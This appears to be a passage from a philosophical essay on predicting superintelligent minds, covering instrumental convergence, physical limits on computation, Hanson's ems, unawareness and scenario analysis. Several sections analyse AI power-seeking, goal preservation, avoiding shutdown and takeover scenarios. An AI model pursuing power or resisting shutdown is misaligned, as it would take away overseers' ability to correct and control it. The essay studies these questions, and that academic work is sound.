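- Sia is more likely to choose actions whose results are more certain. A gamble over many worlds averages good and bad together, while a sure thing may be the best of all. In one of his illustrations with three actions, the chances are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.
- In many decisions, she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose that if she keeps them she can choose prize a or prize b, and that if she changes them she will certainly take a. She then compares one possible world with the better of two others. If all three are equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three.
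- She is more likely to choose actions that allow more choices later. If she can take the first of five prizes today or wait for the others, she waits unless the first is her favourite, so she waits 80 per cent of the time.

He finds no similar bias towards survival, better thinking, technology or resources. A preference for more choices can work against survival. For example, Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette that offers her the same choice again if she lives. All else being equal, she is likely to play. An option can also be more likely than another and still be unlikely. A person asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either.

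One weakness of this model is that it leaves out how orderly most goals are. A mind that wants paperclips will like a world with a million and one of them about as much as one with a million, whereas Sia might love the first and hate the second. A reader of Gallow's draft thought that most random goals would favour gaining control early and using it later. Gallow was not confident of this, and in a similar exchange he pointed out that two of the biases he describes conflict, because plans with many later choices are more numerous but also less predictable. He asked critics which probabilities they would use instead. This is a fair question, but critics who answer it with facts about how people train AI are no longer predicting a mind they know nothing about.

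In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the thesis that they will. He measures power by what an agent can bring about, and assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. One position gives more power than another if it allows every outcome the other does and at least one more. Suppose the weaker position allows outcomes 1 and 2, while the stronger also allows 3. An agent with random preferences favours outcome 3 a third of the time, and then it chooses the stronger position. Otherwise the two positions are equally good, and it picks one at random. It therefore chooses the stronger position two times out of three, and never has a reason to prefer the weaker one.

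This differs from Gallow's even odds because the two models treat outcomes differently. Tarsney's agent cares only about where it ends up, so outcome 1 is worth the same from either position. Gallow's Sia may also care how she got there. If she loves computing π, she might dislike interrupting it to take over a power station, even if she would compute more digits in the end. Tarsney accepts that an agent might be averse to power itself, but replies that someone who knows nothing about its preferences has no more reason to expect an aversion than an attraction, so the thesis might survive in a weaker form.

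Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals will choose. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes. In one position, it can rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise one outcome's probability to 25 per cent and leave the rest at about 8 per cent each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 0.92 from the second. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 0.11 from the first and 0.25 from the second. The two agents would therefore choose different positions, so nobody can predict a random agent's choice without knowing how many of the outcomes it likes.

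The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since an agent that can bring about anything can bring about whatever it wants. It is much weaker if many powerful agents keep one another in check. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that states also seek power, but a state may still care a little about people elsewhere and not obliterate every competitor. Power also need not come at anyone's expense. Tarsney gives the example of friends so polite that they accept any pizza topping that anyone suggests, so each has absolute power over the pizza.

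Gallow's results support keeping one's goals more than anything else on Bostrom's list, but there are exceptions. If other agents can inspect a machine's goals, the machine might get better deals by changing them, just as a trader does better if customers can see that she values honesty. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) argues that in some environments a machine would change even its final goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that dropping a goal is not irrational in the relevant sense, because an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue a goal it has. This shows that rationality alone does not rule out changing goals, but an agent that compares its options by its present goals will still usually have a reason to keep them.

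The thesis therefore supports some conditional predictions, such as that a system will probably gain resources if it pursues a lasting goal, cares mainly about results and can gain them easily. Thorstad doubts that future systems will be so single-minded, partly because language models already understand moral reasons. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said it would not and gave good reasons. This is evidence against expecting systems to misread instructions as crudely as the one in Russell's example, but a model that gives the right answer may still act differently when it is running a laboratory.

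### Limits on every mind

Some predictions don't depend on what a mind wants. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Nielsen gave examples of things no AI could do, however dominant it became. According to special relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. There is no evidence that this is possible, and there is good reason to think it isn't. A superintelligence on Mars would therefore probably have to wait at least six minutes for a reply from Earth, and usually much longer.

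His second example is that nobody can build a machine that copies an unknown quantum state. Quantum systems can be in combinations of states, and quantum mechanics requires a machine to treat a combination as the sum of what it does to each part. Suppose it turns A into AA and B into BB. Given A + B, it must then produce AA + BB. But two copies of A + B would be

(A + B)(A + B) = AA + AB + BA + BB

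which is something else. Physicists found this result in 1982 with facts that they had known since the 1920s. Nielsen concluded that people can still discover important limits on future technology without any new physics.

His third example is a computer science problem called Succinct Circuit Value. A short description specifies an enormous electronic circuit, and the task is to work out its output. Mathematicians have proved that, in the worst case, the time an ordinary computer needs grows exponentially with the length of the description. Nielsen stated that the proof also covers quantum computers, but nobody has proved that the problem is hard for them, though most experts expect it is.

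Proofs that a problem is hard in the worst case do not rule out much in practice. Perfect play in chess, extended to boards of any size, is provably hard in this sense, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov without playing perfectly. A machine would likewise need only good enough plans to take over the world, not a solution to every case of a hard problem. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* lists the contrary idea, that complexity theory would prevent such a takeover, among common reactions to the dangers of AI.

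Physics also limits how much a mind can compute with a given supply of energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat. A bit can be 0 or 1, and erasing it leaves only one possibility. By the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings must gain at least as much disorder as the bit loses, and they gain it as heat. The smallest possible amount is

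E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, E is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, therefore allows about 3.5 × 10²⁹ erasures a second. That is a limit on any mind at that temperature, whatever it is thinking about. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, the same power would allow a hundred times as many.

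However, the bound applies only to erasing information, and a computer can avoid most erasing. A machine that replaces 3 and 4 with their sum, 7, loses information, since 7 could also come from 2 and 5. If it keeps the 3, it can subtract to get the 4 back. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can do any calculation reversibly. It keeps a record of its steps, copies the answer and then runs backwards to clear the record. Reversible computers need extra memory, have to run slowly to waste little energy, and must still erase some bits to correct errors. Even so, 3.5 × 10²⁹ is not the greatest possible number of operations a second.

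She could also be wrong because our understanding of physics changes. In 1862 Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun had probably not shone for more than 100 million years, since no known source of energy could have lasted longer. The Sun is in fact about 4.6 billion years old and is powered by nuclear fusion, which he did not know about. But the discovery of fusion did not overturn the conservation of energy. A limit that follows from a well-tested law is not certain, but it is safer than one that rests on a list of known mechanisms, which fails when somebody finds another.

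Physics can also show what is possible. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, calls this exploratory engineering: people analyse machines that nobody can build yet, using established science and generous safety margins. They do not ask which design future engineers will choose, only whether at least one design would work. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did something similar in 1903, when he worked out how a rocket could leave the Earth. His equation is

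v = u ln(m₀/m₁)

where v is the speed gained, u the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the rocket's mass at the start and m₁ its mass when the fuel is gone. With hydrogen and oxygen, u is about 4.4 kilometres a second, and reaching orbit takes about 9.4, including losses. The rocket must then start with about 8.5 times its final mass, so 88 per cent of it has to be fuel. That is difficult but possible, and a reader in 1903 could have known it without foreseeing a single detail of the Apollo programme.

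Drexler applied the method to machines that build things molecule by molecule, most fully in *Nanosystems* (1992). The chemist Richard Smalley objected that such machines could not place atoms as freely as Drexler's designs seemed to require, because the machines' own atoms would get in the way and stick to the atoms being moved. They never settled the dispute, which shows that a careful analysis may still leave out something important. Even if the designs work, a superintelligence that could build the machines might not do so, because it might have found something better or have no use for what they make.

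Forecasters can predict more by combining physical limits with means that many different goals share. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilization might capture most of its star's light. The energy it used would eventually have to leave as heat, so astronomers could look for stars that are unusually bright in the infrared. This prediction assumes that energy is conserved and, less certainly, that the inhabitants want a lot of it, but it doesn't require a theory of how they think. Astronomers have searched but have so far confirmed no such civilization.

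### Competition and values

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed attempt to predict a world of new minds with ordinary social science. Hanson assumes that engineers learn to scan human brains and run them on computers before anyone builds other machines as capable as people. He calls the resulting minds "ems". They think and feel much like the people they were scanned from, but anyone with the hardware can copy them.

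He then applies standard economics. Suppose an em lawyer earns $50 an hour and costs $5 an hour to run. Each new copy initially earns $45 an hour in profit, so people keep making copies until the extra lawyers push the wage down to nearly $5. The most productive ems would have the most copies, and Hanson expects the great majority of ems to descend from perhaps a few hundred people. The economy might double every month or so, because factories could make workers as fast as they make other goods. The argument doesn't require ems to care about money. If some refuse to work for $5, those that accept will make more copies of themselves and soon outnumber them.

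Hanson's argument combines inheritance, one of Bostrom's grounds for prediction, with competition, and both parts depend on conditions that may not hold. Hanson can use economics because his ems are separate people with familiar motives who sell their time to others. Ada's thousand copies, which merge at six o'clock, do not fit that description. If minds routinely merged, or bought one another's skills without hiring anyone, there might be no separate workers to pay. Hanson could answer that a copy would still need electricity and hardware, and that minds which produced more than they used would still spread. That answer is plausible, but it no longer uses the concept of a wage, so it loses much of the detail that makes the book interesting. Competition might also end if a government limited copying or one agent became strong enough to ignore its rivals.

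In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom based his predictions on a superintelligence's values. He argued that it will have the values its creators give it, unless they make a serious mistake. Only a few values are likely, because only a few are common among the influential people who might create it. A superintelligence might conceivably want to turn the universe into park benches, but Bostrom found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one that did. Given great power and enough time, the superintelligence will arrange matter to produce as much of the chosen value as possible. Bostrom concluded that the future has a small number of "tracks", each ending in the state that best satisfies one value, and that once events are on a track they will follow it to the end.

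The track hypothesis requires that some value be worth maximizing, and many values are not. A person may want a good marriage, an interesting job and fair laws without wanting the largest possible amount of anything. A company's founders, its engineers and the government that regulates it may also disagree, and their compromise need not resemble any of the states that Bostrom described. Bostrom also assumed that a superintelligence would never change its deepest values. Gallow's argument gives some reason to expect this, but a bias towards keeping desires at each decision does not make them permanent. If a mind faced ten separate decisions like the one in Gallow's example, each with a two-thirds chance that it kept its desires, it would keep them throughout less than 2 per cent of the time. Real systems may be much more stable than Sia, but researchers would have to study them to find out.

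Bostrom later lost confidence that a superintelligence would have the values its creators intended. In 1998 he treated unintended values as the result of a serious mistake. By 2014 he thought he could see the outlines of an argument that the default outcome of creating superintelligence is existential catastrophe, because people might fail to give it the values they meant to. He now based his predictions on what almost any agent would want rather than on what the creators want.

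Hanson and Bostrom both apply present-day concepts to a world those concepts may not fit. Hanson's predictions depend on wages and separate workers, and Bostrom's depend on an agent with a fixed goal. The predictions still have some value because people can check whether the conditions for each concept hold, but confidence in them should fall as minds become less like separate people with lasting aims.

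### How much each route assumes about the mind

Predictions based on physical and computational limits require the fewest assumptions about a mind, only that it is a physical system and computes something. They would hold even for a mind with no goals, and a critic could dispute them only by disputing the physics or mathematics, on grounds unrelated to minds. But these limits leave almost everything about what a mind will do undetermined. For example, two civilizations could use the same gigawatt of power, one to simulate happy lives and the other miserable ones.

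To make predictions from shared means, a forecaster must assume that the mind has goals, chooses its actions to achieve them and cares more about results than about how it gets them. She can then predict some of its behaviour, such as that it will probably try to avoid being switched off.

To predict the outcome a mind will bring about without predicting its moves, an observer must know what its goal is and that it can achieve it. In chess, the rules define the goal and past games establish the player's rating, so the observer can be 99 per cent confident of doing better than chance. With a new superintelligence, the observer would have no rules that define its goal and no past results that show its ability.

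Predictions based on competition and inherited values require the most assumptions. The predictions in *The Age of Em* hold only if the minds keep human motives and remain separate enough to compete for work. The track hypothesis holds only if one mind has a single fixed goal, its makers successfully chose that goal, and nobody else is strong enough to stop that mind.

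## Reasoning when the models are doubtful and the possibilities incomplete

A forecaster who applies Hanson's economics to a world of copied minds can be unsure in three ways. She may not know whether wages there will fall by half or by nine-tenths, but she can give each outcome a probability. She may also doubt those probabilities because she doubts whether economics still works when employers can copy their workers. This is model uncertainty, doubt about whether the theory or calculation behind a probability is correct. Finally, she may never have thought of some possibilities that matter, such as minds that merge in the evening. This is called unawareness. Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty among outcomes the forecaster has thought of, and with one more step it can handle model uncertainty. Unawareness is harder, and there may be no general method for it.

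### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's authors have really calculated how likely the catastrophe is if their argument is sound, and they may have made a mistake. The probability that a reader needs is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

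where X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. Say the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9 per cent of it comes from the possible flaw. Even if the report's authors had called the catastrophe impossible, so that P(X|A) was 0, the total would hardly change.

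The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but according to one statistical model they would retract between 1 and 10 in every 1,000 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are also never retracted. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate was too low because he did not know that radioactivity produces heat, much as his estimate for the Sun was too low because he did not know about its source of heat. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999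 through an error of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

In 1999 physicists estimated that an American collider had less than a two in a billion chance per year of producing a kind of matter that could consume the Earth. Their argument had about thirty steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw somewhere. Safety arguments of this kind relied on the fact that cosmic rays have hit the Moon and stars for billions of years without destroying them. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap that other experts had missed. If such disasters were common, observers would still find themselves on one of the few planets that had survived. The corrected argument gave an even lower risk.

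*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano has spoken of disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It contrasts this with a remark by another physicist, Lisa Randall, that a prediction of low risk means nothing if the assumptions behind it are much more uncertain. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that low.

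Independent arguments can reduce the problem. If two arguments for safety each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Arguments that share a theory are not independent, because one mistake in the theory could ruin them all.

Ord and colleagues accept that they could be wrong too, but show that this makes little difference. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the report's estimate of one in a billion is right and a 10 per cent chance that their estimate of one in a million is right, the average is still about one in ten million.

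The same formula applies to confident claims about posthuman futures. Doubt about an argument moves the probability of disaster towards whatever one would believe without the argument, so it can lower the probability as well as raise it. Suppose a pessimist argues that superintelligence is 99.9 per cent certain to kill everyone, and an optimist puts the chance at 0.1 per cent. A reader gives each argument a 20 per cent chance of being flawed, and would put the risk at 30 per cent without either argument. If she reads only the pessimist, she should put the risk at 0.8 × 0.999 + 0.2 × 0.3, or about 86 per cent. If she reads only the optimist, the same calculation gives about 6 per cent, sixty times his estimate.

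Neither writer can justify a figure so close to certainty with an argument that has a 20 per cent chance of being flawed, and 20 per cent is a low estimate for arguments about minds that nobody has observed. Claims about physical limits also depend on a theory, but that theory has been tested much more thoroughly.

The reader's 30 per cent is the least reliable number in this calculation. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what probability to assign to a disaster if the argument against it fails. To estimate that probability, the reader has to think of possibilities that the argument's author left out, and she may miss them too.

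### Popper on future knowledge

Karl Popper argued that any such list is bound to miss some of the most important possibilities. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued against the belief, which he attributed to Marx among others, that history follows laws that let us foresee its course. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) sets out Popper's reasoning in five steps. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, because anyone who knew today what people will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. So nobody can predict the course of history, there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics, and the search for laws of historical destiny fails.

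Malthus, for example, predicted mass starvation based on the population growth and food supply he knew about, but he could not have known what farmers and chemists would later learn. Marx's case is odder because his own books added to the knowledge he needed to predict. McDonough points out that capitalists could read in them about the weaknesses of capitalism and change their practices to avoid a revolution.

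Popper conceded that he had not refuted every kind of social prediction. Economists, for instance, can still predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. His argument rules out even less than this concession suggests. A mathematician cannot state next year's proof of a theorem without having already proved it, but she can predict that somebody will find a proof. An engineer can likewise expect batteries to be cheaper in five years without knowing which improvement will make them so, just as someone can predict that Deep Blue will win without predicting its moves.

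New knowledge also doesn't affect many predictions. Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse a century ahead, whatever chemists discover in the meantime, because nobody can move the Moon. A superintelligence might be able to move it, and the more a civilization can alter, the more predictions its discoveries can upset. Popper's argument therefore applies to more predictions in a posthuman world than in ours. It also applies to the superintelligence itself, because Popper's formal proof concerns what any scientific predictor can predict about its own future results, and he meant it to cover calculating machines as well as scientists. A superintelligence might foresee what humans will discover, but not everything that it will discover itself.

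Popper therefore gives a good reason to think that any list of posthuman outcomes is incomplete. He does not show that the listed outcomes are improbable, or that a forecaster must drop them when she thinks of another.

### How beliefs should change when the list grows

In Bayesian reasoning, a person assigns probabilities to possibilities and learns by ruling some of them out. If she thinks rain, snow and sunshine are equally likely and then learns that it is too warm for snow, she gives rain and sunshine a probability of one half each. This method works only for possibilities she has already listed. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson give the example of Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904 when coal was the obvious alternative. Scientists had discovered the greenhouse effect in the nineteenth century, but the people who chose hydropower had not thought of it as a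 reason for their choice, so they had no probability for global warming that they could later revise.

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed in *Reverse Bayesianism* that when someone learns of a new possibility, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. Consider a forecaster who gives a probability of 0.6 to humans staying in control of the world and 0.4 to machines taking over. She then hears for the first time that people might merge with machines, and gives this a probability of 0.2. The rule does not set that number, but it does determine how the old possibilities share the remaining 0.8. She multiplies each old probability by 0.8 and gets 0.48 and 0.32, so human control is still one and a half times as likely as a takeover.

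Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that discovering a new possibility can also give you evidence about the old ones. They therefore object to a rule that seems sensible, which is that a new possibility should take probability from the old ones in proportion, leaving their relative probabilities unchanged. For example, you see your partner, who said she was working late, enter your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise party, which had not occurred to you. You can now rationally think an affair less likely, relative to an innocent friendship, than you did before.

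Their second example describes the existing outcomes in more detail without adding new ones. You think that tonight's film at the local cinema is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. Then you realize that the film's language might be easy or difficult, and that the owner probably prefers easy films. You now think the language has an 80 per cent chance of being easy, and that 75 per cent of easy films but only 30 per cent of difficult ones are thrillers. The probability of a thriller rises to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.66, almost twice that of a comedy.

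The same could happen to the forecaster. If people can merge with machines, brains and computers may have more in common than she supposed, and machines that match humans may be easier to build. She might then reasonably give human control a probability of 0.35 and a takeover 0.45, which reverses their order.

Defenders of the rule have tried to separate the discovery of a new possibility from what that discovery reveals. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, distinguishes revising one's set of possibilities from then extending one's beliefs to the new set. He argues that nobody can state a rule for the second stage without a theory of the first. Steele and Stefánsson considered a different split, in which the ratios stay fixed when the person thinks of the new possibility and change immediately afterwards through ordinary learning. They rejected it as artificial because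 the person learns nothing further to explain the change. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of the old possibilities.

When a forecaster thinks of a new possibility, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones should stay fixed only if the new possibility is irrelevant to comparing them. She can't check this for ideas she hasn't had yet. If she now judges one posthuman outcome to be twice as likely as another, her next good idea could change that ratio, even if the idea concerns a third outcome.

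### Giving a probability to "something we have not thought of"

She could prepare for such ideas by adding an entry to her list for everything she has missed, which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all covering every remaining possibility can have a definite meaning, because defining the remainder would require some grasp of the complete set. In *Beyond Uncertainty* they defend a more modest "subjective catch-all", which stands for a broad class of possibilities that a person suspects she is missing and may later be able to describe. Someone planning a day at the beach might assign probabilities of 0.4 to sunshine, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to some other weather, without having thought of mist.

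They also propose a way to check the 0.2 given to other weather. If you expect that thinking of some examples would lead you to raise it to 0.3, and that the extra thought would only make you aware of more possibilities, you should give it 0.3 now. A forecaster who finds every year that her list of AI outcomes was too short should set aside more probability for the outcomes still missing.

A catch-all can have a value as well as a probability. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a policy-maker who is considering whether to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Under every outcome she has listed, she would rather spray than not, yet she decides against it because nobody has tried this on a global scale. Her choice is consistent if she expects the unlisted outcomes to be bad enough. For example, if the listed outcomes have a total probability of 0.8 and an average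 gain of 10, and the rest have an average loss of 60, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−60) = −4

and she should refrain. With an average loss of less than 40, she should go ahead.

Nobody can observe the figure of 60, but the policy-maker might base it on how often surprises from earlier technologies were harmful. Karni and Vierø (2016) also assign a utility to unknown consequences, which Steele and Stefánsson interpret as a measure of how much someone likes surprises in general. A record of past surprises seems a better guide, because someone who enjoys surprises at a film festival may still dread them in the stratosphere.

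That record is much less helpful for posthuman futures. Its surprises came from human inventions in human societies, and a forecaster must decide whether they belong to the same reference class as the work of a superintelligence. A catch-all for posthuman outcomes is also hard to update, because the forecaster would have to say how likely today's evidence is if something she cannot describe is going to happen. A detective can make this kind of estimate for a culprit who is not on her list of suspects, because she knows roughly how likely people in general are to leave, say, muddy footprints. The forecaster can still avoid overconfidence in the outcomes on her list by setting aside some probability for the catch-all, but the value she gives it will be little more than a guess.

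### Two kinds of cluelessness

A poor estimate of the unknown is only a nuisance when planning a day at the beach, but it may matter more than anything else to someone trying to do the most good over the whole future. The philosopher Hilary Greaves begins *Cluelessness* (2016) with a person who helps an old lady across the road. This slightly delays both of them, and then other people they meet, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of seconds can change which child they have, and so everything that child and its descendants will do. These consequences are far larger than the benefit to the old lady.

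Greaves rejects two reassuring replies. The number of people affected grows with each generation, so the effects do not fade like ripples on a pond. We also can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of effects, so a hundred times as many effects make it about ten times as large. We therefore have almost no idea whether helping her will actually turn out for the best.

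Greaves calls such cases simple cluelessness and thinks they need not trouble anyone. The delay might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might the absence of a delay, and there is no more reason to expect one than the other. The two possibilities cancel out in the expected value, so only the benefit to the old lady remains. This argument relies on a principle of indifference, which can fail when people can divide up the possibilities in different ways. But here Greaves needs to compare only two symmetric hypotheses, which is a natural division if any is.

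Complex cluelessness arises when a person has reasons on both sides and cannot weigh them. A donor might fund research that makes AI systems more reliable. That could prevent accidents, or it could persuade companies to deploy the systems sooner, leaving less time to prepare for more dangerous ones. The donor has some evidence for each of these different mechanisms, so she cannot simply assume that their effects cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes the distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves allows. If the two kinds of case are not clearly distinct, the reassuring argument about the old lady becomes less secure, and the donor's problem remains.

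### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, adds that the donor has not thought of many of the futures her choice could affect. He addresses impartial altruists, who count everybody's welfare equally, however distant in space or time. They cannot calculate an ordinary expected value over futures they cannot conceive of, and he argues that their intuitions do not account for the missing futures precisely enough. He therefore replaces the single expected value with an imprecise one that accounts for unawareness, and argues that such values do not let us rank one strategy above another.

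A simplified version shows what the argument depends on. On the outcomes that the donor has listed, option A is better than option B by 3 units on average. She gives the unlisted outcomes a total probability of w, and all she can say about them is that they favour A or B by at most 10 units on average. A's overall advantage then lies between

3(1 − w) − 10w and 3(1 − w) + 10w.

If w is 0.1, the range is 1.7 to 3.7, and A is better despite her ignorance. If w is 0.6, the range is −4.8 to 7.2, and she cannot rank the options. She loses the ability to rank them when w rises above about 0.23. DiGiovanni has good reason to think that the unlisted outcomes matter a great deal for decisions about the far future, since people keep finding considerations that reverse their earlier judgements. But it does not follow that they matter as much for every decision.

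*The Train to Arbitraryland*, a published entry in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, objects that no clear line separates problems we understand well enough to trust our best guess from those where we must suspend judgement. DiGiovanni recognizes some version of this difficulty but places "promoting the impartial good" among the problems where we must suspend judgement. The lack of a clear line does not help the donor much if her decision is far from the borderline cases.

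In a later summary, also called *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni recast the argument as three premises. One is that an altruist who prefers one option to another must in some sense expect that an idealized version of herself, able to add up all the consequences, would share that preference. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* notes that she might come to expect this indirectly, without estimating the consequences herself. This is possible in principle, since chess spectators can use ratings to predict who will win. But ratings are based on past results, and nobody has a record of which charitable donations turned out best over a million years.

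### Acting without a complete list

The donor could choose robust options, which do well under many different models of the future. The Svalbard seed vault in Norway opened in 2008 to keep spare copies of the world's crop seeds, and in 2015 researchers withdrew seeds to replace a collection near Aleppo that they could no longer use because of the Syrian war. The vault's founders did not need to foresee that war, because the same store protects against many kinds of loss. This is some evidence that robustness extends to unlisted dangers, but it extends only to worlds that resemble the listed ones in the relevant way. For example, a seed vault would not help posthumans who don't eat. The donor also cannot test an option against models that nobody has thought of.

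The donor could also keep her options open until she knows more. Steele and Stefánsson support this by arguing that someone who gives something up to limit the choices of her more aware future self is giving it up to act on less information. They make an exception for changes that transform a person's values, and becoming posthuman may well be such a change. Waiting can also do more harm than good. Suppose an irreversible project is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 10, so it is worth nothing on average, and waiting a year loses 1 whatever happens. If the donor is sure to learn the outcome during that year, she can go ahead only if it is good, and waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If she has only a 10 per cent chance of learning it, waiting is worth 0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5. Keeping options open is therefore worthwhile only if people are likely to learn something useful in time and will still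 be able to act on it, which a superintelligence that took control could prevent.

Finally, she could act on the near-term effects she can foresee. DiGiovanni's argument is much weaker over a decade than over a million years, because fewer unlisted outcomes have time to matter. If a safety test would prevent accidents next year, that is a reason to require it, even if nobody knows how it will affect the year 3000. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* similarly recommends starting with the reasons for and against particular actions instead of estimating total welfare. This avoids the paralysis that Bostrom saw in radical scepticism about the future.

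However, a strictly impartial altruist must explain why next year's accidents should decide her choice when later effects could be far larger. In simple cases, Greaves's answer is that the later effects give her no reason either way, but the donor's case is complex. She could instead accept that she has a stronger duty to prevent harm she can foresee than to pursue the best total outcome. Many people already believe this, but accepting it means giving up the strict impartiality that DiGiovanni's argument assumes.

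## What scenarios and fiction about such futures can establish

A donor who cannot list every outcome that matters can still work through a few in detail. A scenario is a connected story of how events could go, and its author does not claim that they will go that way. Planners, philosophers and novelists have all written scenarios about minds beyond the human range, but for different purposes, and a story that serves one purpose well may be useless for another.

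### Consistency, consequences and signs

Vinge's 1998 reply to his critics was full of scenarios, and he warned at the start that they contradicted one another, which he called "a natural characteristic of scenarios". He was right, because only claims about what will happen have to agree. A town council can consistently plan for both a flood and a drought. But the parts of a single scenario must fit together, and an author can check whether they do by writing the story.

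In one of Vinge's stories, two states run military programmes to build a superhuman mind, and both believe that whoever succeeds first will win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology and take very big risks in the final hours. Vinge thought this might lead to a real extinction. Two governments could therefore bring about a disaster that neither wants. The story also suggests that neither side would need to gamble if each could verify that the other had stopped.

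Arithmetic can expose contradictions that readers of a story easily miss. In Hanson's world of copied minds, the economy might double every month or so. If an author let this continue for ten years, the economy would grow by a factor of 2¹²⁰, or about 10³⁶. If energy use grew at the same rate from today's roughly 20 trillion watts, the inhabitants would need the Sun's whole output in less than four years. The author must end the growth early, find another source of energy, or explain how the economy can grow without more energy.

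Vinge also valued scenarios because they suggest "symptoms to watch for". To find some, he imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why machines never came to equal humans. The analyst blames "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", according to which the greatest possible effectiveness of software, E, grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware, H:

E = k log₂ H

where k is a constant. If H doubles every two years, log₂ H rises by 1 every two years, so software improves by the same fixed amount however enormous the hardware becomes. In this future, attempts to build very complex systems keep ending in failure. Vinge did not claim that the law is true, and he admitted that he had given no way to measure effectiveness.

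Vinge suggested watching how programmers work to judge whether Murphy's Counterpoint was coming true. Failed projects would be a poor sign, since some would also fail on the way to the singularity. If programmers kept to deterministic methods, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to non-deterministic, biological approaches for the most powerful hardware, the singularity was more likely, and within ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems.

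Fourteen years later, in 2012, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and engineers now train the leading AI systems on examples instead of writing out their rules. Because Vinge named this sign in advance and it supports one of his scenarios over the other, it is better evidence than a resemblance noticed afterwards. But researchers have also often found that each tenfold increase in computing brings roughly the same gain, as the formula implies, so events may be combining parts of both stories.

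### Porter's matrix

An author who presents two scenarios may have overlooked many others. Mitchell Porter, another commentator in the 1998 symposium, proposed finding them by collecting all the existing scenarios, including those without a singularity, and identifying the assumptions on which they differ. Each assumption answers a question, and each question becomes one axis of a matrix. Each cell represents one combination of answers, and an empty cell is a kind of scenario that nobody has developed.

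Two questions define a matrix. The entry for slow change with several competitors is a scenario by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Vinge mentions in his reply.

| | One project leads | Several compete |
|---|---|---|
| **Change takes weeks** | One mind takes control before anyone can respond | Two states gamble in the final hours |
| **Change takes decades** | (empty) | Old-style humans keep the Earth, with fierce competition elsewhere |

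To fill the empty cell, an author has to explain what could hold off every rival for decades. A treaty or a monopoly on making advanced computer chips might do it. The main benefit of the exercise is that it can lead the author to consider factors, such as chip factories, that they hadn't thought about before.

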